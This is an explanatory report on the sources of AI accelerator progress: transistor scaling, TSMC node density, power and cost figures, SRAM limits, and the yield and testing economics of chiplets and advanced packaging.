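# Smaller transistors, chiplets and advanced packaging as sources of AI hardware progress

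## How an AI accelerator is built and how its progress is measured

An AI accelerator is a processor module with its own fast memory, built for the parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best-known examples. For decades, processors improved mainly because manufacturers kept shrinking the transistor, the electrical switch that all digital circuits are built from. Makers of AI accelerators still use smaller transistors when they can get them, but they also join several pieces of silicon in one housing, stack memory beside them, and design the processor, network, cooling and software together. Many in the industry think progress increasingly depends on these other methods. Forecasting how much AI computation a dollar will buy requires judging how far that view is right.

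### From wafer to rack

A few companies, including Nvidia and Google, design accelerators. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that nearly all of them send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing. TSMC starts from a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds transistors and wiring on it layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects the pattern of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and later steps etch that pattern into the material underneath. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Finally, TSMC cuts the wafer into individual pieces called dies.

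A process node is one generation of this manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N3 or N2. The number in the name once referred to a length on the chip, but it is now only a label. A newer node normally fits more transistors into each square millimetre. Yield is the fraction of dies that work. It is lower for larger dies, because they are more likely to contain a flaw and a single flaw can ruin a die. Doubling a die's area therefore more than doubles the cost of each working die.

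There is also a hard limit on the area a machine can print in one exposure. Masks measure 6 by 6 inches, and the machine shrinks their image fourfold on the wafer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?*. This leaves a standard field of 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*). Engineers call this maximum the reticle limit ("reticle" is another word for the mask).

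Nvidia has worked close to this limit for years. In a conference presentation on the company's Blackwell GPU, Tirumala and Wong (2024) give the die areas of three earlier generations: Volta at 815 square millimetres, Ampere at 826 and Hopper at 814. Transistor counts rose from 21 billion to 80 billion over those generations while die area barely changed, so all of the growth came from higher density. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors on more than 1,600 square millimetres, which is possible only because it consists of two dies.

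The limit on die size is unlikely to rise soon. ASML's newest machines, the "high-NA" series, print features 1.7 times smaller but expose only half the usual field, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*. To print a large die with them, a manufacturer has to stitch two exposures together precisely. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC announced a plan for 12-inch masks that would make stitching unnecessary, with a pilot line by 2031 and readiness for production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). TechSpot notes that the larger masks would only let the new machines print dies as large as existing equipment can. For the next several years, a designer who wants much more than 858 square millimetres of processor silicon will usually need more than one die.

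The package is the assembly that holds the dies, connects them to one another and links them to the circuit board. In Blackwell, a 10-terabyte-per-second connection joins the two processor dies. Each die has four blocks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, and the eight blocks hold 192 gigabytes in total, according to The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2025). Each block is a stack of memory dies, connected to the processor by more wires than an ordinary circuit board can carry, so the dies sit on or beside a layer of much finer wiring inside the package. Such methods are called advanced packaging.

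Packages are installed in servers and servers in racks, where network links connect them. Nvidia's link, NVLink, gives each Blackwell package 1.8 terabytes per second to its neighbours, compared with 8 terabytes per second from the package's HBM and 10 between its two dies. Data moves more slowly the further it has to travel from the processor, so much of the engineering in an AI system goes into keeping data close. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a rack of Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, in which 72 packages are connected so tightly that they behave as a single accelerator. Engineers call such a group a scale-up domain, and slower networks connect it to other groups.

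The word "chip" can now mean either a die or a package, so performance "per chip" can differ by a factor of two for the same hardware. Nvidia said in 2025 that it would start counting dies in its product names, which would have changed the name of the 72-package rack from "NVL72" to "NVL144". According to Lockwood, it was still using "NVL72" at the start of 2026.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

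Moore's law began as an observation about cost, though people usually quote it as a doubling of transistors every two years. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reasoned that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each component gets cheaper. Past a certain point, falling yield outweighs the saving and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore estimated that this number had been doubling every year, and projected that it would reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

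Moore drew his line through only five points, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the law. The two-year doubling is a later revision, and popular versions tend to leave out cost. That omission matters because the number of transistors on a chip can keep rising after the price of each has stopped falling. Constantin's 2023 essay *The Transistor Cliff* argues that the price per transistor stopped falling as early as 2011.

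Moore also saw routes to progress besides smaller transistors. In the 1965 article, Moore wrote that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller functions, packaged separately and then connected, which is close to what AI chip designers do now. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth of chips into higher density and larger area, and attributed much of a 65,000-fold increase to density.

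Density alone would have run into trouble with heat. Transistors give off heat as they work, and a chip with ever more of them would eventually melt, as The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) points out. The way around this came from IBM. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed what happens when an engineer divides every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, divides the voltages by κ as well, and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ:

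- Current (I) and capacitance (C) both fall by κ.
- The delay of a circuit, which is proportional to VC/I, falls by κ, so the circuit runs faster.
- The power it draws, VI, falls by κ².
- Its area also falls by κ², so power per unit of area stays the same.

A manufacturer could thus pack κ² times as many circuits into the same area and run them κ times faster without better cooling. Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with κ = 5 by making one set of transistors with a gate insulator 1,000 ångströms thick and another with one 200 ångströms thick. After they scaled voltage and current by a factor of five, the measurements from the two sets nearly matched.

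Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because of leakage, a problem already described in the 1974 paper. Some current flows through a transistor even when it is off. This current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops below the threshold at which the transistor turns on, but how steeply it falls depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Dennard and colleagues noted that this behaviour "does not scale as desired". At the voltages of 1974, leakage hardly mattered for logic circuits. But scaling requires lowering the threshold along with the supply voltage, and every 60 to 100 millivolts off the threshold multiplies the leakage roughly tenfold. Designers eventually had to stop lowering the voltage. If dimensions shrink by a factor of κ at constant voltage, each switching event uses 1/κ as much energy, but κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area, so power per unit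 of area rises by a factor of κ even at the same clock speed. Constantin dates the flattening of clock speeds to 2004. Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors for parallel processing units, which suit AI well. But power now constrains every design, and a single AI accelerator draws around 1,000 watts.

### What the performance figures count

Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one multiplication or addition. The speed depends heavily on the number format, which is how many bits the processor uses for each number. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but it also allows smaller circuits and leaves less data to move, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia gives the combined speed of 40,000 Rubin GPUs as 160 exaFLOP/s (160 × 10¹⁸) in 16-bit formats and 2,000 exaFLOP/s, 12.5 times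 as much, for inference (running finished models) in its 4-bit format.

One remedy is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, which gives bit-operations per second. US export law uses such a measure, called "total processing performance". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets one threshold at 4,800 trillion bit-operations per second. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16. The Bureau also defines "performance density" as total processing performance divided by the area of the logic dies made on modern processes. Even in bit-operations per second, Rubin's 4-bit inference figure is about three times its 16-bit one, because Nvidia increased the speed of low-precision formats by more than the reduction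 in bits alone would account for.

Sparsity can also make quoted speeds misleading. Some processors can skip zeros in the data, and manufacturers may quote a speed that assumes a favorable number of them. Tirumala and Wong list 20 petaFLOP/s for Blackwell in a 4-bit format, while the comparison with Rubin in Tom's Hardware implies 10, the speed without skipping. The Bureau counts only this "dense" speed, which is the better one for comparing generations.

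All these numbers are also peak figures. In a study of accelerators up to 2023, Epoch AI estimated that AI training achieves between 20% and 70% of peak speed. The processor spends the rest of the time waiting, often for data from memory or other accelerators. Better memory or networking can therefore raise useful output without changing the peak figure.

Price-performance is computing performance divided by purchase price, and the choice of price can matter as much as the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. It uses the price of the accelerator module without the server. For Nvidia's products this is the selling price, which includes Nvidia's margin, while for Google's TPUs it is what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On this basis, a TPU v6e delivers almost six times as many bit-operations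 per dollar as Nvidia's H100 did at its 2025 price of $26,000. Part of the gap is Nvidia's profit, and an outside buyer of TPUs would probably pay more than Google does.

### Four measures that can part ways

A hypothetical accelerator has one 800-square-millimetre die, performs 8,000 trillion bit-operations per second, draws 800 watts and sells for $20,000. The table shows how several changes would affect it. All the figures are invented.

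| Version | Per package (trillion bit-operations per second) | Per mm² | Per watt | Per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: one die, $20,000 | 8,000 | 10 | 10 | 400 |
| Two dies, $40,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 10 | 400 |
| Two dies, harder assembly, $44,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 10 | 364 |
| The same at a 10% slower clock and 1,200 watts | 14,400 | 9 | 12 | 327 |
| One die on a newer node, $28,000 | 10,400 | 13 | 13 | 371 |
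| Original at a reduced price of $16,000 | 8,000 | 10 | 10 | 500 |

Doubling the silicon doubles performance per package but can leave every other measure unchanged, including performance per dollar, because the price doubles too. If assembly is difficult and some packages fail, the larger product delivers less performance per dollar, even though its performance per package is higher. Slowing the clock by a tenth and lowering the voltage with it improves energy efficiency but worsens the other measures. The newer node improves area and energy efficiency, but in this example its price rises faster than its performance. The largest gain in performance per dollar in the table comes from a seller accepting a smaller margin, with no change in engineering.

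The table leaves out some real benefits. Two dies in one package exchange data much faster than two separate packages can, so the doubled product may do more useful work than two of the originals. Whether it does depends on the workload and cannot be determined from the peak figures.

### The claim in four premises

TSMC presented a version of the industry's view at its 2026 technology symposium in Europe. It argued that shrinking transistors remains essential, but that future gains will increasingly depend on advanced packaging and system integration (Silicon Semiconductor, *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*, 2026). TSMC sells both newer nodes and packaging, so it knows the subject well but also has a financial interest in this conclusion.

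For forecasters a good deal hangs on it. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, an older model fitted to 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, attributed almost all progress to transistor size and the number of processing cores, and predicted that progress would stop between roughly 2027 and 2035 as transistors reached their physical limits. If other sources can carry on the trend, that date loses much of its meaning. The argument that they can do so rests on four premises:

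1. Gains from new process nodes have slowed.
2. Gains from other sources have continued.
3. Those gains lower the cost of computation and do not merely enlarge the product.
4. Those gains can continue.

A slowdown in nodes could show up in density, energy or cost per transistor, and a node may do well on one of these and badly on another. Performance per package can easily overstate continued gains from other sources, since the two-die accelerator in the table would improve on that measure without making computation any cheaper. The premise about cost needs figures per dollar, preferably with manufacturing cost separated from the seller's margin. Past gains do not establish that gains can continue, because some sources of progress run out. Number formats are the clearest example. A designer who has gone from 32 bits to 4 can halve the width only twice more, and Epoch AI judges that most of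 the easy gains there are already gone.

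## What a new process node still delivers

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI accelerators, so its own figures are a good place to check whether gains from new nodes have slowed. For decades, manufacturers aimed to shrink key features to 0.7 times their previous size every 18 to 24 months (LaPedus, 2025, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*). Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, each generation fitted roughly twice as many transistors into the same area.

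The table below lists TSMC's stated figures for each node since N7. Most come from TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* and *Logic*, and the newest come from a symposium announcement by TSMC (2026). The N3 and N3E rows draw on Frumusanu's *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology* (2020), AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Five 3nm Process Technologies, Adds FinFlex For Design Flexibility* and Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. "Logic" density covers only the circuits that compute, while "chip" density assumes a typical mix of circuits. The last two columns are alternatives, so a designer can take the extra speed, the power saving, or some of each.

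| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Density | Speed at same power | Power at same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | N16 | 3× logic | +30% | −55% |
| N5 | 2020 | N7 | 1.84× logic | +15% | −30% |
| N3 | late 2022 | N5 | 1.7× logic | +10–15% | −25–30% |
| N3E | 2023 | N5 | 1.6× logic, 1.3× chip | +18% | −34% |
| N2 | late 2025 | N3 | over 1.15× chip | +15% | −30% |
| N2P | 2026 | N3E | 1.2× logic, 1.15× chip | +18% | −36% |
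| A16 | 2026 (target) | N2P | up to 1.10× chip | +8–10% | −15–20% |
| N2U | 2028 (planned) | N2P | 1.02–1.03× logic | +3–4% | −8–10% |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | N2 | over 1.2× logic | up to +15% | up to −30% |
| A13 | 2029 (planned) | A14 | 6% less area | not stated | not stated |

Growth in logic density has slowed sharply. N5 came two years after N7 with 1.84 times the density, a pace that doubles density every 2.3 years. A14 will come three years after N2 with about 1.2 times the density, and at that pace doubling takes more than eleven years. The steps between full nodes are smaller still. A13 is a direct shrink of A14 that saves 6% of the area, and N2U increases density by 2% to 3% through design-technology co-optimisation, which adjusts circuit layouts and the manufacturing process to suit each other. New lithography machines will not change this soon. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei,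 said on the company's third-quarter earnings call that it plans to start using ASML's high-NA machines only in 2030 (transcribed in *台积电法说会*, 张, 2026).

Power savings have held up much better than density gains. Each full node since N5 has cut power by around 30% at the same speed, and TSMC promises a cut of up to 30% for A14. The yearly improvement has still fallen, from about 16% to about 11%, because nodes now arrive every three years instead of every two.

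These are a manufacturer's claims about its own products, and the ones for future nodes are targets. They also describe favourable cases, since few dies consist only of logic.

### Why parts of a die shrink unequally

A processor die contains logic, memory, and analog and input-output circuits. The memory is SRAM (static random-access memory), which mostly serves as cache, a small, fast store for data that the processor will soon need again. AI processors use a lot of SRAM because fetching data from outside the die is slow.

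When TSMC announced N3 in 2020, it promised 1.7 times the density for logic, 1.2 times for SRAM and 1.1 times for analog circuits, as Frumusanu reported. A die's new area is the sum of its parts' areas, each divided by its own density gain. Using a rule of thumb of 70% SRAM and 30% logic, Frumusanu calculated that a die would shrink by at most 26%, although its logic would shrink by 42%.

Even that was too optimistic, because SRAM shrank less than promised. The memory cell, the circuit that holds one bit, shrank by only 5% on N3 and not at all on the improved N3E, according to Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*. With N3E's actual gains, Frumusanu's example die shrinks by only 11%, and SRAM grows from 70% to 79% of its area. Dies with more logic shrink more. DVHardware's example, a phone processor with 60% logic, 30% SRAM and 10% analog and input-output circuits,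 would shrink by 35% to 40% from N7 to N5.

| Node | Area of densest SRAM cell (µm²) | SRAM density including control circuits (megabits per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | 0.021 | 32 |
| N3 | 0.0199 | 33.6 |
| N3E | 0.021 | 31.8 |
| N2 | 0.021 | 38.1 |

The standard SRAM cell has six transistors. It must keep its value when the processor reads it but change when the processor writes a new one, and adjusting the relative strength of the transistors to make reading safer makes writing harder. Random differences between transistors matter more as the transistors get smaller, and almost all of the hundreds of millions of cells on a die must work. In nodes from N16 to N3, transistors conduct through vertical fins of silicon. Designers can shrink a logic circuit by giving each transistor fewer fins, but the densest SRAM cells already had only one fin per transistor.

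N2 increased SRAM density without shrinking the cell. An article by Tom's Hardware, written before TSMC published the details, gave N2's cell as 0.0175 square micrometres, but TSMC's conference paper, summarised in TSMC's *Memory*, gives 0.021, the same as N5. The gain came from needing fewer control circuits around the cells. Each column of SRAM cells shares a wire, the bitline, with control circuits at its end. When the processor reads one cell, the others on the bitline leak a little current, and too much leakage makes the signal unreadable. N2's transistors leak less in proportion to the current they carry when on, so a bitline can serve 512 cells instead of 256, LaPedus explains.

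This method can raise density by at most another 25% beyond N2 unless the cell itself shrinks. At 0.021 square micrometres per cell, a square millimetre completely filled with cells would hold about 48 megabits. N5 reached two-thirds of that, and N2 reaches four-fifths. Intel's densest cell on the rival 18A process also measures 0.021 square micrometres.

Analog circuits handle continuous signals, and input-output circuits drive the wires that leave the die. Their size depends mostly on voltages and currents set outside the chip, which better lithography does little to reduce. As logic shrinks and everything else stays the same size, circuits that gain little from an expensive new node take up a growing share of the die, which is one reason to put them on separate dies.

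### Gate-all-around transistors and backside power

N2 is TSMC's first node with gate-all-around transistors. The gate is the electrode that switches current through a silicon channel on and off. In the earlier design, the finFET, the channel is a vertical fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate. This gives the gate better control of the channel, so less current leaks through when the transistor is off, which allows a lower voltage. Designers can also adjust the transistor's strength by choosing the width of the sheets freely, whereas in a finFET they can only add or remove whole fins. The new transistors are harder and more expensive to make. Samsung began shipping them in 2022 and has struggled with yield, according to LaPedus.

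Backside power delivery moves a chip's power wires to the underside of the silicon, where they can be thicker, and leaves the front to the signal wires. In a conventional die, power and signal wires compete for space in the layers above the transistors. Narrower wires have more resistance, so some of the voltage is lost before it reaches the transistors. According to Sean (2026), in *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*, Intel already ships the technology in its 18A process, while A16, TSMC's first node to use it, was still a target for 2026 as of November that year. TSMC will add it to A14 in 2029 and call that version A12. Backside power delivery does little for memory, since running the new power connections through SRAM cells would make the cells significantly larger, as Intel found.

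A16 keeps N2P's gate density, so its power saving of 15% to 20% does not come from smaller transistors. Neither does N2's gain in SRAM density. Some of a new node's gains now come from better wiring, better-shaped transistors and tighter layouts, and a forecaster who equates node progress with smaller transistors will miss them. These gains may not repeat, because a gate that already surrounds the channel cannot cover more sides, and designers can move the power wires to the back of the chip only once.

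### Cost per transistor

Whether a denser node is also a cheaper one depends on the price of a wafer and the number of working transistors on it:

cost per working transistor = wafer price ÷ (wafer area × density × yield)

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The analysis firm TechInsights puts N2's logic density at around 313 million transistors per square millimetre, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. A wafer filled with such logic would hold about 22 trillion transistors. At $30,000 per wafer, a billion transistors would cost $1.36. Transistors on real dies cost more, because the dies include less dense circuits, some dies are lost at the wafer's edge, and some do not work.

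TSMC does not publish wafer prices, and the reported ones conflict. TechPowerUp reports that N5 and N4 wafers rose from $18,000 to about $20,000, and cites Morgan Stanley analysts who put N3 at $20,000 or more. TrendForce relays two conflicting accounts of N2 pricing. EE Times puts an N3 wafer at around $20,000 and an N2 wafer at least 50% higher. Supply-chain sources in Taiwan say N3 already costs $25,000 to $27,000, so N2's $30,000 is an increase of only 10% to 20%.

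The next table combines these prices with TSMC's density figures, using N3E figures for N3 and assuming the same yield on every node. Costs are relative to N5 at $18,000.

| Node and wafer price | Cost per logic transistor | Cost per transistor, typical chip |
|---|---|---|
| N5 at $18,000 | 100 | 100 |
| N3 at $20,000 | 69 | 85 |
| N3 at $26,000 | 90 | 111 |
| N2 at $30,000 | 87 | 111 |

Moving from N3 to N2 raises the cost of a transistor by 25% to 30% if an N3 wafer costs $20,000, but hardly changes it if the wafer costs $26,000. Either way, a logic transistor on N2 costs about 13% less than it did on N5 five years earlier, while a transistor in a typical chip costs about 11% more. If the comparison uses N5's later wafer price of $20,000, a transistor in a typical chip costs exactly the same on both nodes. By the standards of Moore's law, the cost of a transistor has stopped or nearly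 stopped falling since N5.

Others date the end much earlier. The claim that costs bottomed out in 2011 comes from a data series by the consultancy International Business Strategies, which Constantin uses. In that series, the cost rises after the 28-nanometre node and reaches $2.16 at 3 nanometres, a level last seen around 2005. The text of Constantin's essay does not state how many transistors $2.16 buys or which costs are included, so the figure cannot be compared with those above.

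The rising cost per transistor in the series is also hard to reconcile with the gains in density. N7 fitted three times as much logic into the same area as N16, so at equal yield its logic transistors would have cost more only if its wafers cost more than three times as much. For the move from N5 to N3, wafers would have needed to cost at least 60% more, but the highest reported N3 price is only 50% above $18,000. The series could still be right if it includes low yields or other costs that wafer prices leave out. PhoneArena's *Great news for phone buyers* contradicts the series, saying that if N2 wafers cost 50% more than N3 wafers, N2 would be the first major node at which the wafer cost per transistor rose.

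TSMC expects A14 to significantly improve on the cost, speed, power and density of 2-nanometre technology, according to its 2024 annual report, but it gives no figure for cost. At 1.2 times N2's density, an A14 wafer would have to sell for less than $36,000 to make logic transistors cheaper than they are on a $30,000 N2 wafer. The rumoured price for an A16 wafer is $45,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*. That would be 50% more than N2 for at most 10% more density, so buyers would be paying for speed and energy efficiency.

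Yield complicates all these comparisons. It is usually lower on a new node, especially for large dies. Shortly before N5 entered volume production, TSMC's test chips yielded 80% on average, but a die the size of a phone processor would have yielded much less, according to AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*. If a large die yields 80% on an established node and 60% on a new one, the cost of each working transistor rises by a third, enough to cancel the density gain of N2 or A14. Makers of large AI dies therefore have good reason to let smaller phone processors use a new node first.

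The other is TSMC's profit. In the third quarter of 2026 the company's gross margin was 66.4%, so customers paid on average about three times what its products cost to make. Manufacturing cost per transistor can fall while the price rises, and prices have been rising even on old nodes. N5 and N4 wafer prices rose 25% for some customers between early 2021 and 2025. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* describes further increases in 2026, mostly between 5% and 10%. A forecast based on wafer prices therefore depends partly on TSMC's pricing power.

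### Why buyers still want new nodes

If transistors are no longer getting much cheaper, the main reason to move to a new node is energy. Many data centres have a limited electricity supply, so the energy per operation determines how much computing they can do. Cutting the power used by logic by 30% at the same speed allows 43% more computation from the same logic power budget. Four such steps, from N7 through N5, N3E and N2 to A14, would reduce the energy of a logic operation to less than a quarter of its N7 level. Memory and network links also use power and do not improve at this rate, so the gain for a whole system is smaller.

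Slow density growth helps limit heat. N5 fit 1.84 times as many transistors into a square millimetre of logic as N7, and each used 70% as much power at the same speed, so power per square millimetre rose by about 29%. A14 fits 1.2 times as many as N2, and each uses 70% as much power at the same speed, so power per square millimetre falls by 16%. A designer can use that margin to run the circuits faster.

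Density gains also still accumulate across nodes. TSMC counts a fourfold increase from N7 to A14, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026), and multiplying the logic gains in the first table gives 4.2. For typical chips the increase is probably between 2.6 and 3, because SRAM and analog circuits shrink less than logic. These gains take ten years, in which a doubling every two years would have produced a factor of 32.

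For an accelerator maker, the added cost of a better node is also small compared with the product's price. A wafer has room for about 60 dies near the reticle limit, so if N2 wafers cost $10,000 more than N3 wafers, each die costs about $170 more before yield losses. Nvidia's H100 sold for about $26,000 in 2025. A buyer can reasonably accept a higher cost per transistor in return for a third less power.

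The market in 2026 fits this reasoning. In June, TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers a month but could not meet demand, and it planned to raise the price by up to 15%, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026). By September, N3 and N2 were both in short supply. Nvidia and Apple held most of the capacity, and Amazon's chip division was gaining more of N3, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it is now building new N3 plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan and converting N5 equipment to N3.

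Much of this demand is for a node that entered production in 2022, so it shows that buyers will pay for modern silicon but is weaker evidence of how much they value the newest node. N2 offers better evidence. Its share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third, and the company expects to more than double its capacity for the N2 family in 2027. Wei also said that more customers were taking part in A14's development than in N2's at the same stage, and that A14 would be a larger node than N2.

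## Splitting a chip into chiplets and testing the pieces

A designer can also save expensive silicon by putting only part of a processor on a new node, or by dividing the processor among several dies. Dies designed to work together in one package are called chiplets, and companies use them for three reasons: smaller dies yield better, the combined area of several dies can exceed the reticle limit, and each function can be made on the node that suits it. Better yield and cheaper nodes can lower the cost of a given amount of computing, whereas exceeding the reticle limit only makes a larger product possible.

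### How yield depends on area

The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall on a wafer at random and independently of one another. If a wafer has on average D fatal defects per square centimetre, a die of area A has DA of them on average. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability that the die has none:

Y = exp(−DA)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of 800 square millimetres has 0.8 defects on average and a yield of 45%. A die of 200 square millimetres has 0.2 defects on average and a yield of 82%. A manufacturer has to process 1,780 square millimetres of silicon to get one working large die, but 977 square millimetres to get four working small ones, 45% less.

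Real defects tend to cluster. Several defects on one die ruin it only once, so more of the other dies escape. The negative binomial model allows for this:

Y = (1 + DA/α)^(−α)

A smaller α means stronger clustering, and as α grows the formula approaches the Poisson one. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) describes this model as the more realistic of the two, and most of the cost studies below use it. With α = 3, the large die yields 49% and the small one still yields 82%, so splitting saves 40% of the silicon instead of 45%.

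Defect density affects the saving more than the choice of formula does. At 0.05 defects per square centimetre, the saving under the Poisson formula falls to 26%. Chiplets therefore help most on a new node, and the benefit shrinks as the manufacturer learns to reduce defects.

### What splitting adds to the cost

Chiplets have to exchange data that would otherwise stay on one die, and the circuits for this take up space. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) puts the extra area at 10%, based on AMD's EPYC server processors. With this addition, each chiplet in the example measures 220 square millimetres and has a yield of 80%. Producing four working ones takes 1,097 square millimetres of silicon, which reduces the saving from 45% to 38%.

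*CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), an open-source cost model, prices 5-nanometre silicon at $0.25 per square millimetre. At that price, the silicon for one working large die costs $445, and the silicon for four working chiplets costs $274. Splitting the die saves money only if the extra packaging, testing and design cost less than the $171 difference.

Packaging can easily cost that much. In Feng and Ma's model of AMD's processors, splitting saved up to half the cost of the dies, but packaging made up 30% of the cost of the 16-core product. Packages with an interposer, a layer of fine wiring under the dies, are more expensive. For a 7-nanometre system of 900 square millimetres, such packaging cost about as much as the dies. But an AI accelerator usually needs this kind of package for its HBM anyway, so the only extra packaging cost of splitting it is that of attaching more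 dies.

Design is a one-off cost that rises with the number of different dies, since each needs its own masks and verification. Feng and Ma found that an 800-square-millimetre system on a 5-nanometre process, split into two different chiplets, began to pay off only at about two million units. Identical chiplets avoid much of this extra cost because they share one design. Volume also affects the best way to split a chip. Zhang and Shen (2026), in *NOP GENERATOR*, searched for cheap ways to build Nvidia's A100 from chiplets. The best design for 10,000 packages had one-off costs of $51 million, or about $5,100 per package. The best design for 100 million packages had one-off costs of $174 million, less than $2 per package, and needed 12 vertical connections between dies instead of 27.

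Splitting a chip also increases energy use, because sending data between dies takes more power than moving it within one. *ChipletPart* (Graening, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for the cheapest way to divide a design, and compares several versions of one test processor. The two-chiplet version cost 10% more than the six-chiplet version but used 8% less power, so a buyer with a limited electricity supply might well prefer it.

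### Why the saving depends on testing

If a manufacturer assembles four chiplets without testing them, all four work with probability 0.82⁴, or 45%. This equals the yield of the single large die, because exp(−DA/4)⁴ = exp(−DA). Splitting a die doesn't remove defects, so it saves silicon only if the manufacturer tests the pieces and discards the bad ones, losing 200 square millimetres at a time instead of 800. Without tests, chiplets are worse than a single die, since each bad one also ruins a package and the good dies in it.

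A known good die is one tested well enough to be trusted in an expensive package. No test finds every fault, so a known good die can still be faulty. In *CATCH*, if a fraction Y of the dies work and a test catches a fraction c of the bad ones, the fraction that pass is 1 − c(1 − Y), and of these Y / (1 − c(1 − Y)) work. The table applies these formulas to the 200-square-millimetre chiplets, ignoring the extra area for links and any losses during assembly.

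| Bad dies caught | Passing dies that work | Packages with 4 working dies out of 4 | Packages with 16 working dies out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 45% | 4% |
| 50% | 90% | 66% | 19% |
| 95% | 98.9% | 96% | 84% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |

A test that is good enough for four chiplets may be inadequate for sixteen, but more thorough testing eventually costs more than it saves. *CATCH* gives an example of a system with sixteen 50-square-millimetre chiplets made on an immature 3-nanometre process. Total cost was lowest when testing caught 95% of faults. Catching more made testing too expensive, and catching only 50% was the worst option because so many assembled systems had to be scrapped.

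### From wafer probing to system-level test

Conference slides from TestConX (2026) and Hurtarte (2025) list the tests a large AI processor now goes through. According to TestConX, a high-performance chip in 2000 typically went through only two, wafer probing and final test.

| Step | What it mainly catches |
|---|---|
| Wafer probing | Defects from wafer manufacturing |
| Test of separate dies | Damage from cutting the wafer and handling the dies |
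| Burn-in | Weak parts that would fail early in use |
| Tests between assembly steps | Bad connections, and dies damaged during assembly |
| Final test | Faults in the finished package, and parts too slow for the top grade |
| System-level test | Faults that appear only under realistic workloads |

In wafer probing, a machine presses a probe card, which carries many fine contacts, onto the pads of a die still on the wafer. It feeds in test patterns and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Amkor's *Test Flow for Advanced Packages* (2017) notes that this step traditionally checked whether a die functions, not how well it performs. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations*, makers of multi-die packages now move as many functional tests as possible to this step, because a bad die costs least if it is found before it is joined to anything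 else.

A die that passes its tests on the wafer can still fail later. Semiconductor Engineering's *Quest for KGD Drives Singulated Die Screening* explains that cutting the wafer can start cracks that grow when later steps heat the die, and that even stresses too small for inspection to detect can change the die's electrical behaviour. Intel therefore tests dies again after cutting and can also carry out burn-in at this stage, applying heat and electrical stress so that weak parts fail in the factory instead of in a data centre. Burn-in used to be very laborious for bare dies. Tony Moore's undated slides, *Known Good Die*, describe an early procedure that put every die into a temporary package, kept it at 125°C for 160 hours, tested it and then removed it from the package.

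Tests between assembly steps limit how much good material one failure can destroy. Feng and Ma recommend building the package's wiring before attaching the dies, so that faulty wiring does not ruin good dies. According to Amkor, an interposer is hard to check early because the manufacturer can test its vertical connections only after thinning the wafer to expose them. *CATCH* also compared two ways of assembling sixteen dies. In the first, the dies were placed side by side and tested after all were in place. In the second, they were stacked, with each die added only if the stack had passed so far, and this produced less scrap.

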